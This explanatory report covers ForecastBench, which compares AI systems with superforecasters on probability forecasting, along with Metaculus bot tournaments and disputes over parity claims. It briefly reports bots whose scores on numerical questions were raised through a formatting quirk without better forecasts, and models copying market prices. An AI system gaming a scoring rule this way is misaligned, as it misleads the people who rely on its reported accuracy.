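# ForecastBench and Philip Tetlock's work on AI forecasting ability

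## How ForecastBench asks questions and scores the answers

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of how accurately AI systems assign probabilities to future events. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, launched it in 2024 and maintains it. Every two weeks, the institute publishes a new set of yes-or-no questions. Language models and systems built on them submit probabilities, which the institute scores as the outcomes become known. Groups of people have also answered some of the questions, and a public leaderboard places people and AI systems on the same scale.

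Tetlock has been measuring the accuracy of predictions since the 1980s. For the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. The average expert barely beat random guessing and lost to simple rules such as extending the recent trend. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later led a team of volunteers in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The best 2% or so of the volunteers tended to stay accurate from one year to the next, and Tetlock's team called them superforecasters. The word now covers anyone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in Tetlock's tournaments or similar competitions. The expert score on ForecastBench is the superforecaster median, meaning the middle forecast of the superforecasters who answered a question.

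### Why the questions must still be open

A language model is trained on text from before a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. Researchers used to test a model's forecasting with questions whose answers came out after that date. Karger, Chen and colleagues, including Tetlock, introduced the test in *ForecastBench* (2024) and explain there why such a question set does not last. Newer models have later cutoffs and are trained on text that includes the answers. Published cutoffs are also only estimates, and later stages of training can add newer facts to a model. Developers have a financial interest in good scores, and some ways of inflating them are hard to detect. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) list many ways that information from the future can leak into tests, and they urge caution about claims that models forecast as well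 as people.

Leakage is hard to prevent. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports a test of a forecasting system on past ForecastBench questions. Murphy filtered web searches by date, used a language model to screen the results for leaks, and blocked the pages that held the answers. An audit still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that got through.

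ForecastBench avoids all this by using only questions with no known answer on the day forecasts are due. The drawback is that scoring has to wait for the answers, until 2034 for some forecasts made in July 2024.

### One round from start to finish

At midnight UTC every night, the institute's software updates a bank of questions from nine sources. Four of these are prediction markets or forecasting platforms, where a crowd forecast already exists, and their questions are called market questions. The other five are regularly updated data series. The software turns these into dataset questions with a template, for example by asking whether a number will be higher on some later date. Karger and colleagues counted 6,435 single questions in the 2024 bank:

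| Source | What it supplies | Questions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | market questions | 18 |
| Manifold | market questions | 405 |
| Metaculus | market questions | 722 |
| Polymarket | market questions | 915 |
| ACLED | counts of armed conflict, riots and protests | 3,220 |
| DBnomics | public statistics, such as French weather readings | 52 |
| FRED | US economic data | 166 |
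| Wikipedia | tables such as chess ratings and swimming records | 428 |
| Yahoo! Finance | share prices | 509 |

Questions from ACLED make up half the question bank. To keep them from dominating the test, the 2024 design draws an equal number of questions from each source and then spreads those questions across subjects.

One market question in the July 2024 round, taken from Metaculus, was whether a politician in a G20 country would claim before 2025 to have lost a major election because of a deepfake. The Metaculus crowd put the probability at 29% when the institute built the question set. A dataset question in the same round was whether the daily average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, northern France, would be higher on a given later date than on the day forecasts were due. The latest reading was 17.95 degrees.

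The 29% and the 17.95 degrees are freeze values, meaning the crowd forecast or latest data value on the day the question set is built, about ten days before forecasts are due. The 29% helps much more because it is already a forecast, so a forecaster with nothing to add can repeat it. To use the temperature, a forecaster still has to know something about summers in Picardy.

Forecasters give one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days and one, three, five and ten years after the deadline. The Abbeville question's first resolution date was therefore 28 July 2024 and its last was 19 July 2034.

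The ten days between the freeze and the deadline give the institute time to survey people, which it does only occasionally. AI teams have one day. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the questions appear at 00:00 UTC on the due date, and teams must upload their answers by 23:59:59 the same day. Karger and colleagues chose a short window to make the system harder to game, and they made the question set too long for anyone to answer by hand in that time. Models must answer every question. Under the 2024 rules, a missing forecast on a dataset question counts as 50%, and a missing forecast on a market question is replaced by the crowd's forecast on the due date. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some will find the second rule too generous, but it prevents teams from gaining an edge merely by scraping the market websites.

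After the deadline, the software checks for new outcomes every night and updates the leaderboard. Dataset questions resolve to the latest published figure for the relevant date, and market questions resolve according to the platform's decision. The 2024 design also provisionally scored forecasts on market questions that were still open, using the previous day's crowd forecast in place of the outcome.

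### The 2025 redesign and the two leaderboards

The original question set had 1,000 questions, half of which combined two events. For example, a forecaster might have to consider whether the S&P 500 would reach a record high and whether the United States would enter a recession, and give four probabilities: both, neither, and each without the other. The combinations tested whether a model recognizes that some events tend to occur together. They also added many forecasts, because a combination of two dataset questions needed four probabilities at each of eight dates. Conference slides by the ForecastBench (2025) team put the total at about 11,250 forecasts per model per round. Human forecasters received 200 single questions and no combinations.

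In October 2025 the institute relaunched the test with a smaller question set. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe rounds of 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions, with at most 2,250 forecasts per round. All the questions are still yes-or-no, so a good score is not evidence that a model can estimate a quantity such as next quarter's growth rate. In July 2026 the institute announced that it would introduce questions that autumn about quantiles (values that a quantity has a given chance of staying below).

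The relaunch also split the ranking into two leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard covers language models without tools or extra engineering, and they do not see the crowd forecast on market questions. This makes it the better guide to progress in the models themselves. The tournament leaderboard allows any method, including web search, fine-tuning (further training for the task) and combinations of several models. It tracks the most accurate AI forecasts that anyone can produce, with superforecasters as the standard to beat. The institute's own tournament entries get the freeze value in their instructions. The institute told Dominus, whose *The Copier Line* (2026) is an outside analysis of its code and data, that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

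A new model waits 50 days before it appears on either leaderboard, because early scores rest on too few outcomes. GPT-5, for instance, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October. Rankings can still change after that. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute's own analysis found that about 70% of the top quarter on market questions stay there after 50 days. There is now also a preliminary leaderboard. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that a model enters it once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission.

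### From a single forecast to a fair comparison

The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. Always saying 50% gives 0.25. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe.

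Comparing these averages is fair only if everyone answers the same questions. Almost anyone could score close to zero on a question from a 2025 round about whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. Hardly anyone can do much better than 0.25 on whether a share price will rise over the next week. In Murphy's data, differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variance in performance. ForecastBench's forecasters do not all answer the same questions. The superforecasters on the leaderboard made their forecasts in July 2024, and models released in 2025 have never been given any of those questions in a live round.

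The institute's answer is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For dataset questions it estimates difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats every score as a sum:

score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + error

The software finds the effects that best fit all the scores at once. A forecaster's effect then measures skill, adjusted for which questions the forecaster happened to get.

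An invented example shows how this makes it possible to compare forecasters who answered different questions. On question A, the superforecasters score 0.10 and an old model scores 0.16. On question B, the old model scores 0.20 and a new model scores 0.15. The new model's raw score is 0.05 worse than the superforecasters' score. But the old model did worse on B than on A, which suggests that B was harder. The old model was 0.06 worse than the superforecasters on A, and the new model was 0.05 better than the old one on B, so the new model is estimated to be only 0.01 worse than the superforecasters.

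Subtracting each question's difficulty and adding back the average difficulty gives a score that looks like an ordinary Brier score. Dominus reconstructs the published market scores this way. If the superforecasters' effect is set at zero, question A has a difficulty of 0.10 and question B has a difficulty of 0.14, so the average is 0.12. The adjusted scores are then 0.12 for the superforecasters, 0.13 for the new model and 0.18 for the old one.

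This calculation assumes that the old model would have trailed the superforecasters by the same 0.06 on question B. That assumption is weak with two questions. It is more reliable over hundreds of questions and dozens of models, but the method still depends on it, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of GPT-4.5 with the superforecasters is extrapolated through the models in between. A model's skill may also fade as its knowledge goes out of date, which is presumably why, as Dominus reports, the institute drops models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their cutoff.

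Market questions on the tournament leaderboard need no such chain, because every one of them has a market price. The institute measures a question's difficulty by the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Before the institute adds the average back in, a forecaster who always matched that price would have an adjusted score of zero, and one who beat the market overall would have a negative score. The code that Dominus examined matches the description by Bastani and colleagues on this point. It departs from their description on the baseline leaderboard, where it uses fixed effects for market questions too. The institute's reason is that baseline models have no tools, so a current market price would be the wrong comparison for them.

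Dominus worked through the superforecasters' market score as it stood in August 2026. On the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved, their raw Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, 0.0769, gives an adjusted score of 0.0596. That average changes as more questions resolve, so the published score can change without any change to the forecasts.

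Subtracting the whole of the market's Brier score slightly favours people and models that forecast harder questions. Dominus found that when the market's score on a question rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions would move their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour. The institute also tested its method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

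Market and dataset questions each count for half of the overall score used in the ranking. The superforecasters' 57 market questions therefore count as much as their 521 dataset questions, so a few surprising market outcomes could noticeably change their total.

### The Brier Index

A Brier score of 0.0596 is hard for most people to interpret. In March 2026 the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Perfect foresight scores 100, always saying 50% scores 50, and being certain of the wrong answer every time scores 0. The square root of 0.0596 is about 0.244, so the superforecasters' index on market questions is about 75.6, the figure the leaderboard showed. Someone who gave 75.6% to everything that happened and 24.4% to everything that did not would get the same score.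 This does not mean the superforecasters were right 75.6% of the time, because the index also depends on how confident the forecasts are. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that did not would be on the right side of 50% each time but score only 51.

The institute at first claimed that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that it is not, and the institute acknowledged the mistake in an addendum dated 5 March 2026. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance gets an expected index of 58 by saying 70% and 70 by saying 100%, so exaggerating improves the expected index. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration would raise the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

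The incentive shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. In the institute's calculation with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the forecast that maximises the index is very close to 70%. Each model on ForecastBench answers hundreds of questions. Kučinskas and colleagues say the correction doesn't change the ranking, because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the forecaster with the lower average Brier score always has the higher index. If the institute had converted each question's score before averaging, it would in effect have ranked forecasters by their absolute error, and the ranking could have been different.

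## Contests in which people and AI systems answered the same questions

The superforecaster scores on ForecastBench come from a July 2024 contest in which superforecasters and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. The models that took part are now more than two years old, so the result isn't evidence about current AI. It still matters because the leaderboard compares every newer system with the forecasts those superforecasters made.

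### The July 2024 experiment

Karger and colleagues drew 200 single questions from the 1,000 that the models received. They recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person spent about an hour answering 20 of these questions, chosen at random, and every question got at least 40 answers.

The 39 superforecasters had nine days to answer and were guaranteed $1,000, plus bonuses for accuracy. Each started by answering 20 randomly chosen questions alone. About halfway through, the researchers let them see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer more questions if they wished. Each question got an average of eight superforecaster answers, though some got only three. The researchers used the median answer as each group's forecast.

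On the AI side were 17 language models. The simplest prompt asked only for a probability. A longer "scratchpad" prompt told the model to restate the question, list reasons for and against, and consider whether its first estimate was too confident. Some versions added summaries of recent news, some added the freeze values, and some added both. These were the Brier scores of the two human groups and the best model, for outcomes up to 180 days ahead:

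| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the crowd forecast | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

If the superforecasters and Claude had been equally accurate, a gap as large as the one between their scores of 0.096 and 0.122 would have arisen by chance less than one time in a thousand. The test can detect this difference even though the scores' 95% confidence intervals overlap, because people and models tend to find the same questions hard, and comparing them question by question removes much of the noise. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the questions as independent, which could make the result look more certain than it is.

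Claude tied with the public overall, but it did better on dataset questions and worse on market questions, even though its prompt included the crowd forecast. Repeating the crowd forecast from the due date would have scored 0.073. The forecast Claude was given was about ten days older, but most of its shortfall probably came from departing from that forecast.

Retrieved news didn't help either. It worsened Claude's score from 0.122 to 0.127 with the crowd forecast and from 0.136 to 0.139 without it. On the 200 shared questions, news improved GPT-4o's score slightly, from 0.137 to 0.133, when the model also had the crowd forecast, but not when it had the news alone. On the full 1,000 questions, news made GPT-4o's score worse with or without the crowd forecast. This was a weak test of search, because the models saw only GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of the articles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already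 an old model.

The models did worst on the questions that combined two events. People had not answered these, so the researchers calculated human forecasts by multiplying the probabilities people gave for each event, as if the events were independent. With the combined questions included, the superforecasters scored 0.076, the public 0.096 and the best model, GPT-4o, 0.130. The human scores are lower than they were without these questions, partly because each combined question has four possible outcomes. Giving each outcome 25% scores about 0.19, whereas saying 50% on a single question scores 0.25. The models' scores should have fallen for the same reason, but the best of them rose.

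Karger and colleagues argue that the calculation underestimates how well people would have done, because they could have allowed for links between events, such as a recession and a fall in share prices. But it also helped people, because multiplication always produces four probabilities that add up to 100%, whereas the models' own probabilities might not. A fairer comparison would have multiplied the models' forecasts for individual events in the same way.

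### A crowd of people against single models

The main objection to the headline result is that it compares a group of people with individual models. When several people answer a question, some guess too high and others too low, so taking the median cancels part of the error. A group of superforecasters who had talked to one another beat every individual model, but a typical superforecaster working alone might not have. Similarly, a typical member of the public probably did worse than Claude, even though the public median tied with it.

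Karger and colleagues tried combining models. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three prompts each, written by superforecasters, and merged the nine forecasts in three ways, including taking the median. On the full 1,000 questions, the combinations scored between 0.155 and 0.157, while Claude alone scored 0.123 when given the crowd forecast and 0.144 without it. On the 200 questions that people answered, no combination ranked in the top 50.

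The combinations scored about 0.24 on dataset questions, barely better than always saying 50%, although single models using the same prompts scored between about 0.19 and 0.21. On market questions, the combinations scored about 0.07, while the same single models scored between 0.12 and 0.13. Missing forecasts would produce this odd pattern, because the 2024 rules replaced a missing forecast with 50% on dataset questions and with the crowd forecast on market questions. If that is what happened, the experiment provides very little evidence on whether a group of models could have matched a group of superforecasters.

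The market half of the result also rests on only 76 forecasts, which counted as much as the 422 on dataset questions. Many market questions were still open, so the researchers scored those forecasts against the crowd's latest forecast. This method rewards staying close to the crowd and tends to hide an advantage over it. The superforecasters scored 0.074, no better than the 0.073 for copying the crowd's forecast, but they beat the market on the questions that had resolved by August 2026. Their lead over the 2024 models was therefore real, but its exact size on market questions was uncertain.

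Tetlock had already compared a crowd of language models with a crowd of people in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), written with Philipp Schoenegger and two other researchers. They asked 12 models questions from a real forecasting tournament, without giving them any retrieved news. There were 31 yes-or-no questions, according to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a later study of the same idea. The models' median forecast was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of a crowd of 925 people.

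That crowd was made up of tournament entrants, not superforecasters, so it was an easier opponent than the one in the ForecastBench experiment. Karger and colleagues also point out that the small number of questions limits what the study could detect. If the difference between two crowds' Brier scores typically varies by 0.15 from question to question, the average difference over 31 questions would have to reach about 0.05 to be statistically significant. The gap between the superforecasters and Claude in July 2024 was half that, so the study could easily have missed a gap of that size.

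### Professional forecasters against bots on Metaculus

The best current evidence from shared questions comes from FutureEval, a tournament series that Metaculus runs. Anyone can enter a bot, an AI system that submits forecasts automatically and usually searches the web first. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. Metaculus chooses them for their record on its platform, so they are superforecasters in the broad sense.

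*FutureEval Spring Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes the tournament from January to April 2026, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered a random 99 of the questions. They had three days for each one and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that period, so they worked with nearly the same news as the professionals. Metaculus hid each side's forecasts from the other, so the bots could not copy the professionals.

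This design also addresses the objection about comparing crowds with single models, because Metaculus compares a team of professionals with a team of bots. The bot team consists of the ten bots that rank highest on questions the professionals do not answer. Choosing the bots that did best on the 99 shared questions would partly select for luck. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

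Metaculus then calculates a head-to-head score for each question from the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. If the professionals say 70%, the bots say 60% and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. If it doesn't happen, the bots score 100 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about +29. The average over all the shared questions is the result for the season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest figure:

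| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave a 50% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it about 41%. At −1.25, the bots gave it more than 49%. The first four seasons show no clear trend, and Wilson notes that the true figure could have been about −15 throughout. The improvement between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 is much too large to be noise. The series has no comparison with professionals for the second half of 2025, so it can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

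The p-value for Summer 2026 is 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would appear about 94% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 94% chance that they are equally good. The interval in the table is the better guide, because it shows that the result is compatible with a lead of about six points for either team. If the professionals were five points better, a tournament with this much noise would not produce a statistically significant difference about two times in three.

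To show that the teams are equal for practical purposes, Metaculus would have to decide in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Ruling out a gap of more than two points would take about ten times as many questions. The spring data do not show a difference between the teams, but Wilson also warns against treating that result as a tie.

The spring result also favours the professionals more when measured by questions won than by average score. They beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A single question can have a large effect on the average. If the professionals give 10% to something that happens and the bots give 1%, the bots lose 230 points, which moves an average over 99 questions by 2.3, more than the gap in either 2026 season.

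The bots trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions, the only kind that ForecastBench asks, and led by 3.47 on questions with a numerical answer. Both figures come from small samples. Some bot makers had also raised their bots' scores on numerical questions without improving the forecasts. When the answer had to be a whole number, their bots put no probability on the values between whole numbers, which people entering forecasts on a screen could not easily do. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it discovers the problem.

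Individual rankings are still more favourable to people. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. That number fell to four in Summer 2026, Wilson reports, though professionals still took six of the top ten places. Individual rankings are noisier than a comparison of two teams because some of the 274 bots will finish too high or too low by luck, which makes it more impressive that four professionals beat them all.

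The results for different team sizes help answer the question that the 2024 experiment left open. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, although the differences are within the noise. Adding weaker bots worsened the score, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Combining AI forecasts seems to help when the bots are good, but a small team of strong bots does better than a large team that includes weak ones.

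### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with about fifty questions each season. In the final Spring 2026 ranking, people came first and second, and a system from the forecasting company Preseen came third. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) concludes from this that people and AI are in a statistical dead heat, given how much luck affects any forecasting competition. But with that much luck involved, the third-place finish is weak evidence for any conclusion about relative skill, including a dead heat.

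On 20 August 2026, with the Summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports this as a sign that AI is now close to the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with Preseen but is careful about the evidence, comparing such placings to exhibition results. The Fall Cup ends on 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

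An open competition is weaker evidence than FutureEval. Nobody picks the AI contestants in advance, so the bot that places highest does so partly by luck. The people may also be using AI, since de Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use it for research. Entrants also choose how many questions to answer, which can make a rank look better than it is. For example, a bot that Metaculus entered in the Spring 2026 Cup, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review of the evidence, adds that only 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions. The bot also ranked 33rd among those 54, in the lower half, so much of its lead over the rest of the field may have come from answering more questions.

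## The leaderboard since 2024 and the claim of parity

In September 2026 the best specialised AI systems on ForecastBench had a Brier Index score of 68.8, just behind the superforecaster median of 68.9 (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The human forecasts in that comparison still date from July 2024. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford says it is gathering more human forecasts, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

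### From a clear lead to a near tie

When the institute relaunched the leaderboard in October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. These scores were 68% and 60% lower, respectively, than the score for always forecasting 50%. The public median had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

| Date | Scale | Superforecaster median | Best AI system |
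|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.101 |
| March 2026 | adjusted Brier score (lower is better) | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| March 2026 | Brier Index (higher is better) | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| September 2026 | Brier Index (higher is better) | 68.9 | 68.8 |

The two March rows show the same results on the old scale and the new one. The superforecasters' score got worse over the year even though they made no new forecasts. The main reason is explained at the end of this section.

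Bastani and colleagues also projected when AI would match the superforecasters. They fitted a straight line to the best models' scores over time, which were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. The line reached the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In January 2026 the estimate was still November of that year, but by March Kučinskas and colleagues had moved it to March 2027 using Brier scores, or May 2027 using the Brier Index. The two dates differ only because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

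The scores nearly met about six months before the earlier of those dates, though well inside both intervals. The intervals were wide but left out a large source of uncertainty, because they assumed that progress would stay linear. The trend line was based on a small number of models over roughly two years.

The October 2025 projection for dataset questions was more accurate. It was for June 2026, and the institute reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on those questions in May. The October projection for market questions was March 2026, and an AI system first moved ahead at the end of June. Both projected dates were earlier than the one for the overall score because a different model led on each kind of question, and the overall score requires one system to be good at both.

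### How the leading systems work

Most of the AI entries that closed the gap were not plain language models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two outside entries were tied for second place in January 2026. One came from xAI, which gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, web search and a programming tool, then averaged eight of its forecasts.

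The other came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives a final probability. On market questions, if the forecast is far from the market price, a language model reviews it and can change it. The version with this review step beat the version without it by almost 0.01 Brier points, more than half of the superforecasters' 0.017-point lead at the time. Cassi has since improved how the system finds and organises information, but the overall design is similar.

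### What the institute claimed in July

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another AI system, had already claimed parity on ForecastBench, with results statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The system's Brier score was 0.108 and the superforecasters' was 0.111. The questions came from two rounds and had already resolved, so their answers could have leaked to the system. *AI Forecasting in 2026* does not accept this result, among others, as conclusive and recommends live tournaments instead.

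On 16 July 2026, the institute itself announced that several systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters, based on forecasts the systems had made before the outcomes were known. The superforecasters' lead over Cassi's system could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The p-values were lower for two xAI entries (0.16 and 0.15) and one from Google DeepMind (0.14). These three results are weak evidence that the superforecasters were more accurate, and calling all four results "parity" hides that.

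The announcement also set a lower bar than the earlier projections of when the scores would meet, because a system can be statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters while still scoring worse than they do. By September, Cassi or a similar system had nearly closed the gap in scores too, so the distinction matters less now than it did in July.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters. The institute gave this result special weight because market questions often call for judgment about one-off events. It also cautioned that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, that more outcomes could change the ranking, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) cites the announcement for the claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance".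 "Equal" is a fair reading of the announcement, but "beat" is not, at least for the overall score.

Seventeen submissions were also ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. The top three all came from one company, Torchcast, so they are not independent successes. Early leads on this leaderboard have also disappeared before. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March but only one did in April. The institute replies that its analysis of past rankings shows these early results to be robust.

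The company FutureSearch makes a similar claim for its own system. Its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) places the system in the 90th percentile on ForecastBench and ahead of the median superforecaster, but does not specify which leaderboard. No specialised system was ahead overall in Harford's later figures, so the claim may refer to dataset questions.

### Old forecasts and new questions

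Good Judgment responded to the July announcement eight days later with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. The institute accepts part of this, acknowledging in its own caveats that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

The problem is worse for dataset questions, where the comparison runs through a series of older models and each step adds error. Developers have also had two years to study the question templates, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. A team that tunes its system to those templates can raise its score without getting better at forecasting in general. The institute plans to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026.

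The comparison on market questions needs no chain, but it assumes that beating the market by a given amount is as hard now as it was in 2024. If prices have become more accurate, for example because traders now use AI, the comparison is unfair to the newer systems.

The better evidence against Good Judgment's position comes from the FutureEval tournaments on Metaculus, where Wilson found no significant difference between professionals and bots in either season of 2026. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as showing that professionals beat the bots "by a large margin", but that result is from the seasons up to mid-2025.

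### Whether the superforecasters had a fair test

Good Judgment also describes the superforecasters as "working largely alone" and says in its April article that they did not work in teams. This is at best partly right, because Karger and colleagues' experiment included a group stage.

The remaining objection is that the group was small and hurried. It averaged eight superforecasters per question, while Good Judgment normally assigns at least 16, has some of them argue against the group's view, and lets everyone update as news arrives. A team like that would probably have done somewhat better. But letting it update after the deadline would have been unfair, because the AI systems also had to commit to one forecast.

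The opposite objection is that the benchmark compares single models with a crowd of people. This applies much less to the leading systems of 2026 than to GPT-4.5, because Cassi combines several models and xAI averages several forecasts.

The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Forecasters can do well on many dataset questions by looking up a long data series and working out how often something has happened, which language models can do quickly. Good Judgment says nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city. The institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on such questions, which is why it stressed the result on market questions.

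But market questions are a mixed group too. The examples in the July announcement included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions "in market clothing". Dominus found that about half of all market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Traders considered these questions almost settled, so forecasters had little room to show good judgment on them.

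The result is still informative. Superforecasters led on dataset questions until May 2026, so AI's advantage in looking things up had not been enough by itself to match them. But parity on this mix of questions is weak evidence that AI can match superforecasters on questions such as how a new government will behave in its first crisis. Good Judgment reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients. It admits that the sample is small, and it also has a commercial interest in the answer.

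### Copying the market price

The institute shows a market price to the models in its own tournament entries, and some of them copied it. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.5 ranked first among the models on market questions even though newer models had joined the leaderboard. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. On 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market price, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

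Prediction markets are accurate, so a model can score well by copying their prices, but that score reveals very little about the model. A model with web access could do even better by looking up a newer price. On market questions, models were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year on the baseline leaderboard, where they see no prices, and by 0.015 on the tournament leaderboard.

Ordinary models score much higher on market questions when they are shown the market price. The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price, and Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs. The typical score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse on average.

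This also complicates the claim that language models have overtaken the public. The models that pushed the public median down to 22nd place in 2025 were mostly on the tournament leaderboard and had market prices in their instructions. In Harford's figures from September 2026, ordinary language models without special tuning scored just over 61, still below the public's 62.8. These are presumably the baseline models, which did not see the prices, while people did, so neither comparison is entirely fair.

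Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not mention copying and that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently. Cassi's system compares its forecast with the market price as one of its steps. The superforecasters also used market prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

But copying the market price is not enough to match the superforecasters. Dominus calculated that submitting the price from the due date, which is newer than the one in the instructions, would score about 72.3. In August, the superforecasters stood at 75.6 on market questions and Cassi at 76.6. To reach those scores by more than luck, a forecaster has to depart from the market price in the right direction. It may still need the price as a starting point, and if so, its score on market questions is a poor guide to how it would do where no market exists.

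Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, tried to measure what forecasters contribute beyond the market price. It predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added a forecaster's probabilities and measured how much the predictions improved. Across 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, adding an ordinary language model's forecasts raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1% of its value, with no sign that newer models did better. Adding superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%.

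The human figure comes from one round with 56 market questions. Vaticinus also develops forecasting systems, and the models tested were mainly the ones the institute runs, not systems like Cassi's. Outside entries that do their own research scored somewhat higher, but Vaticinus considers that result fragile. The study is good evidence that ordinary models add little to a market price, but it doesn't settle the question about the leading systems.

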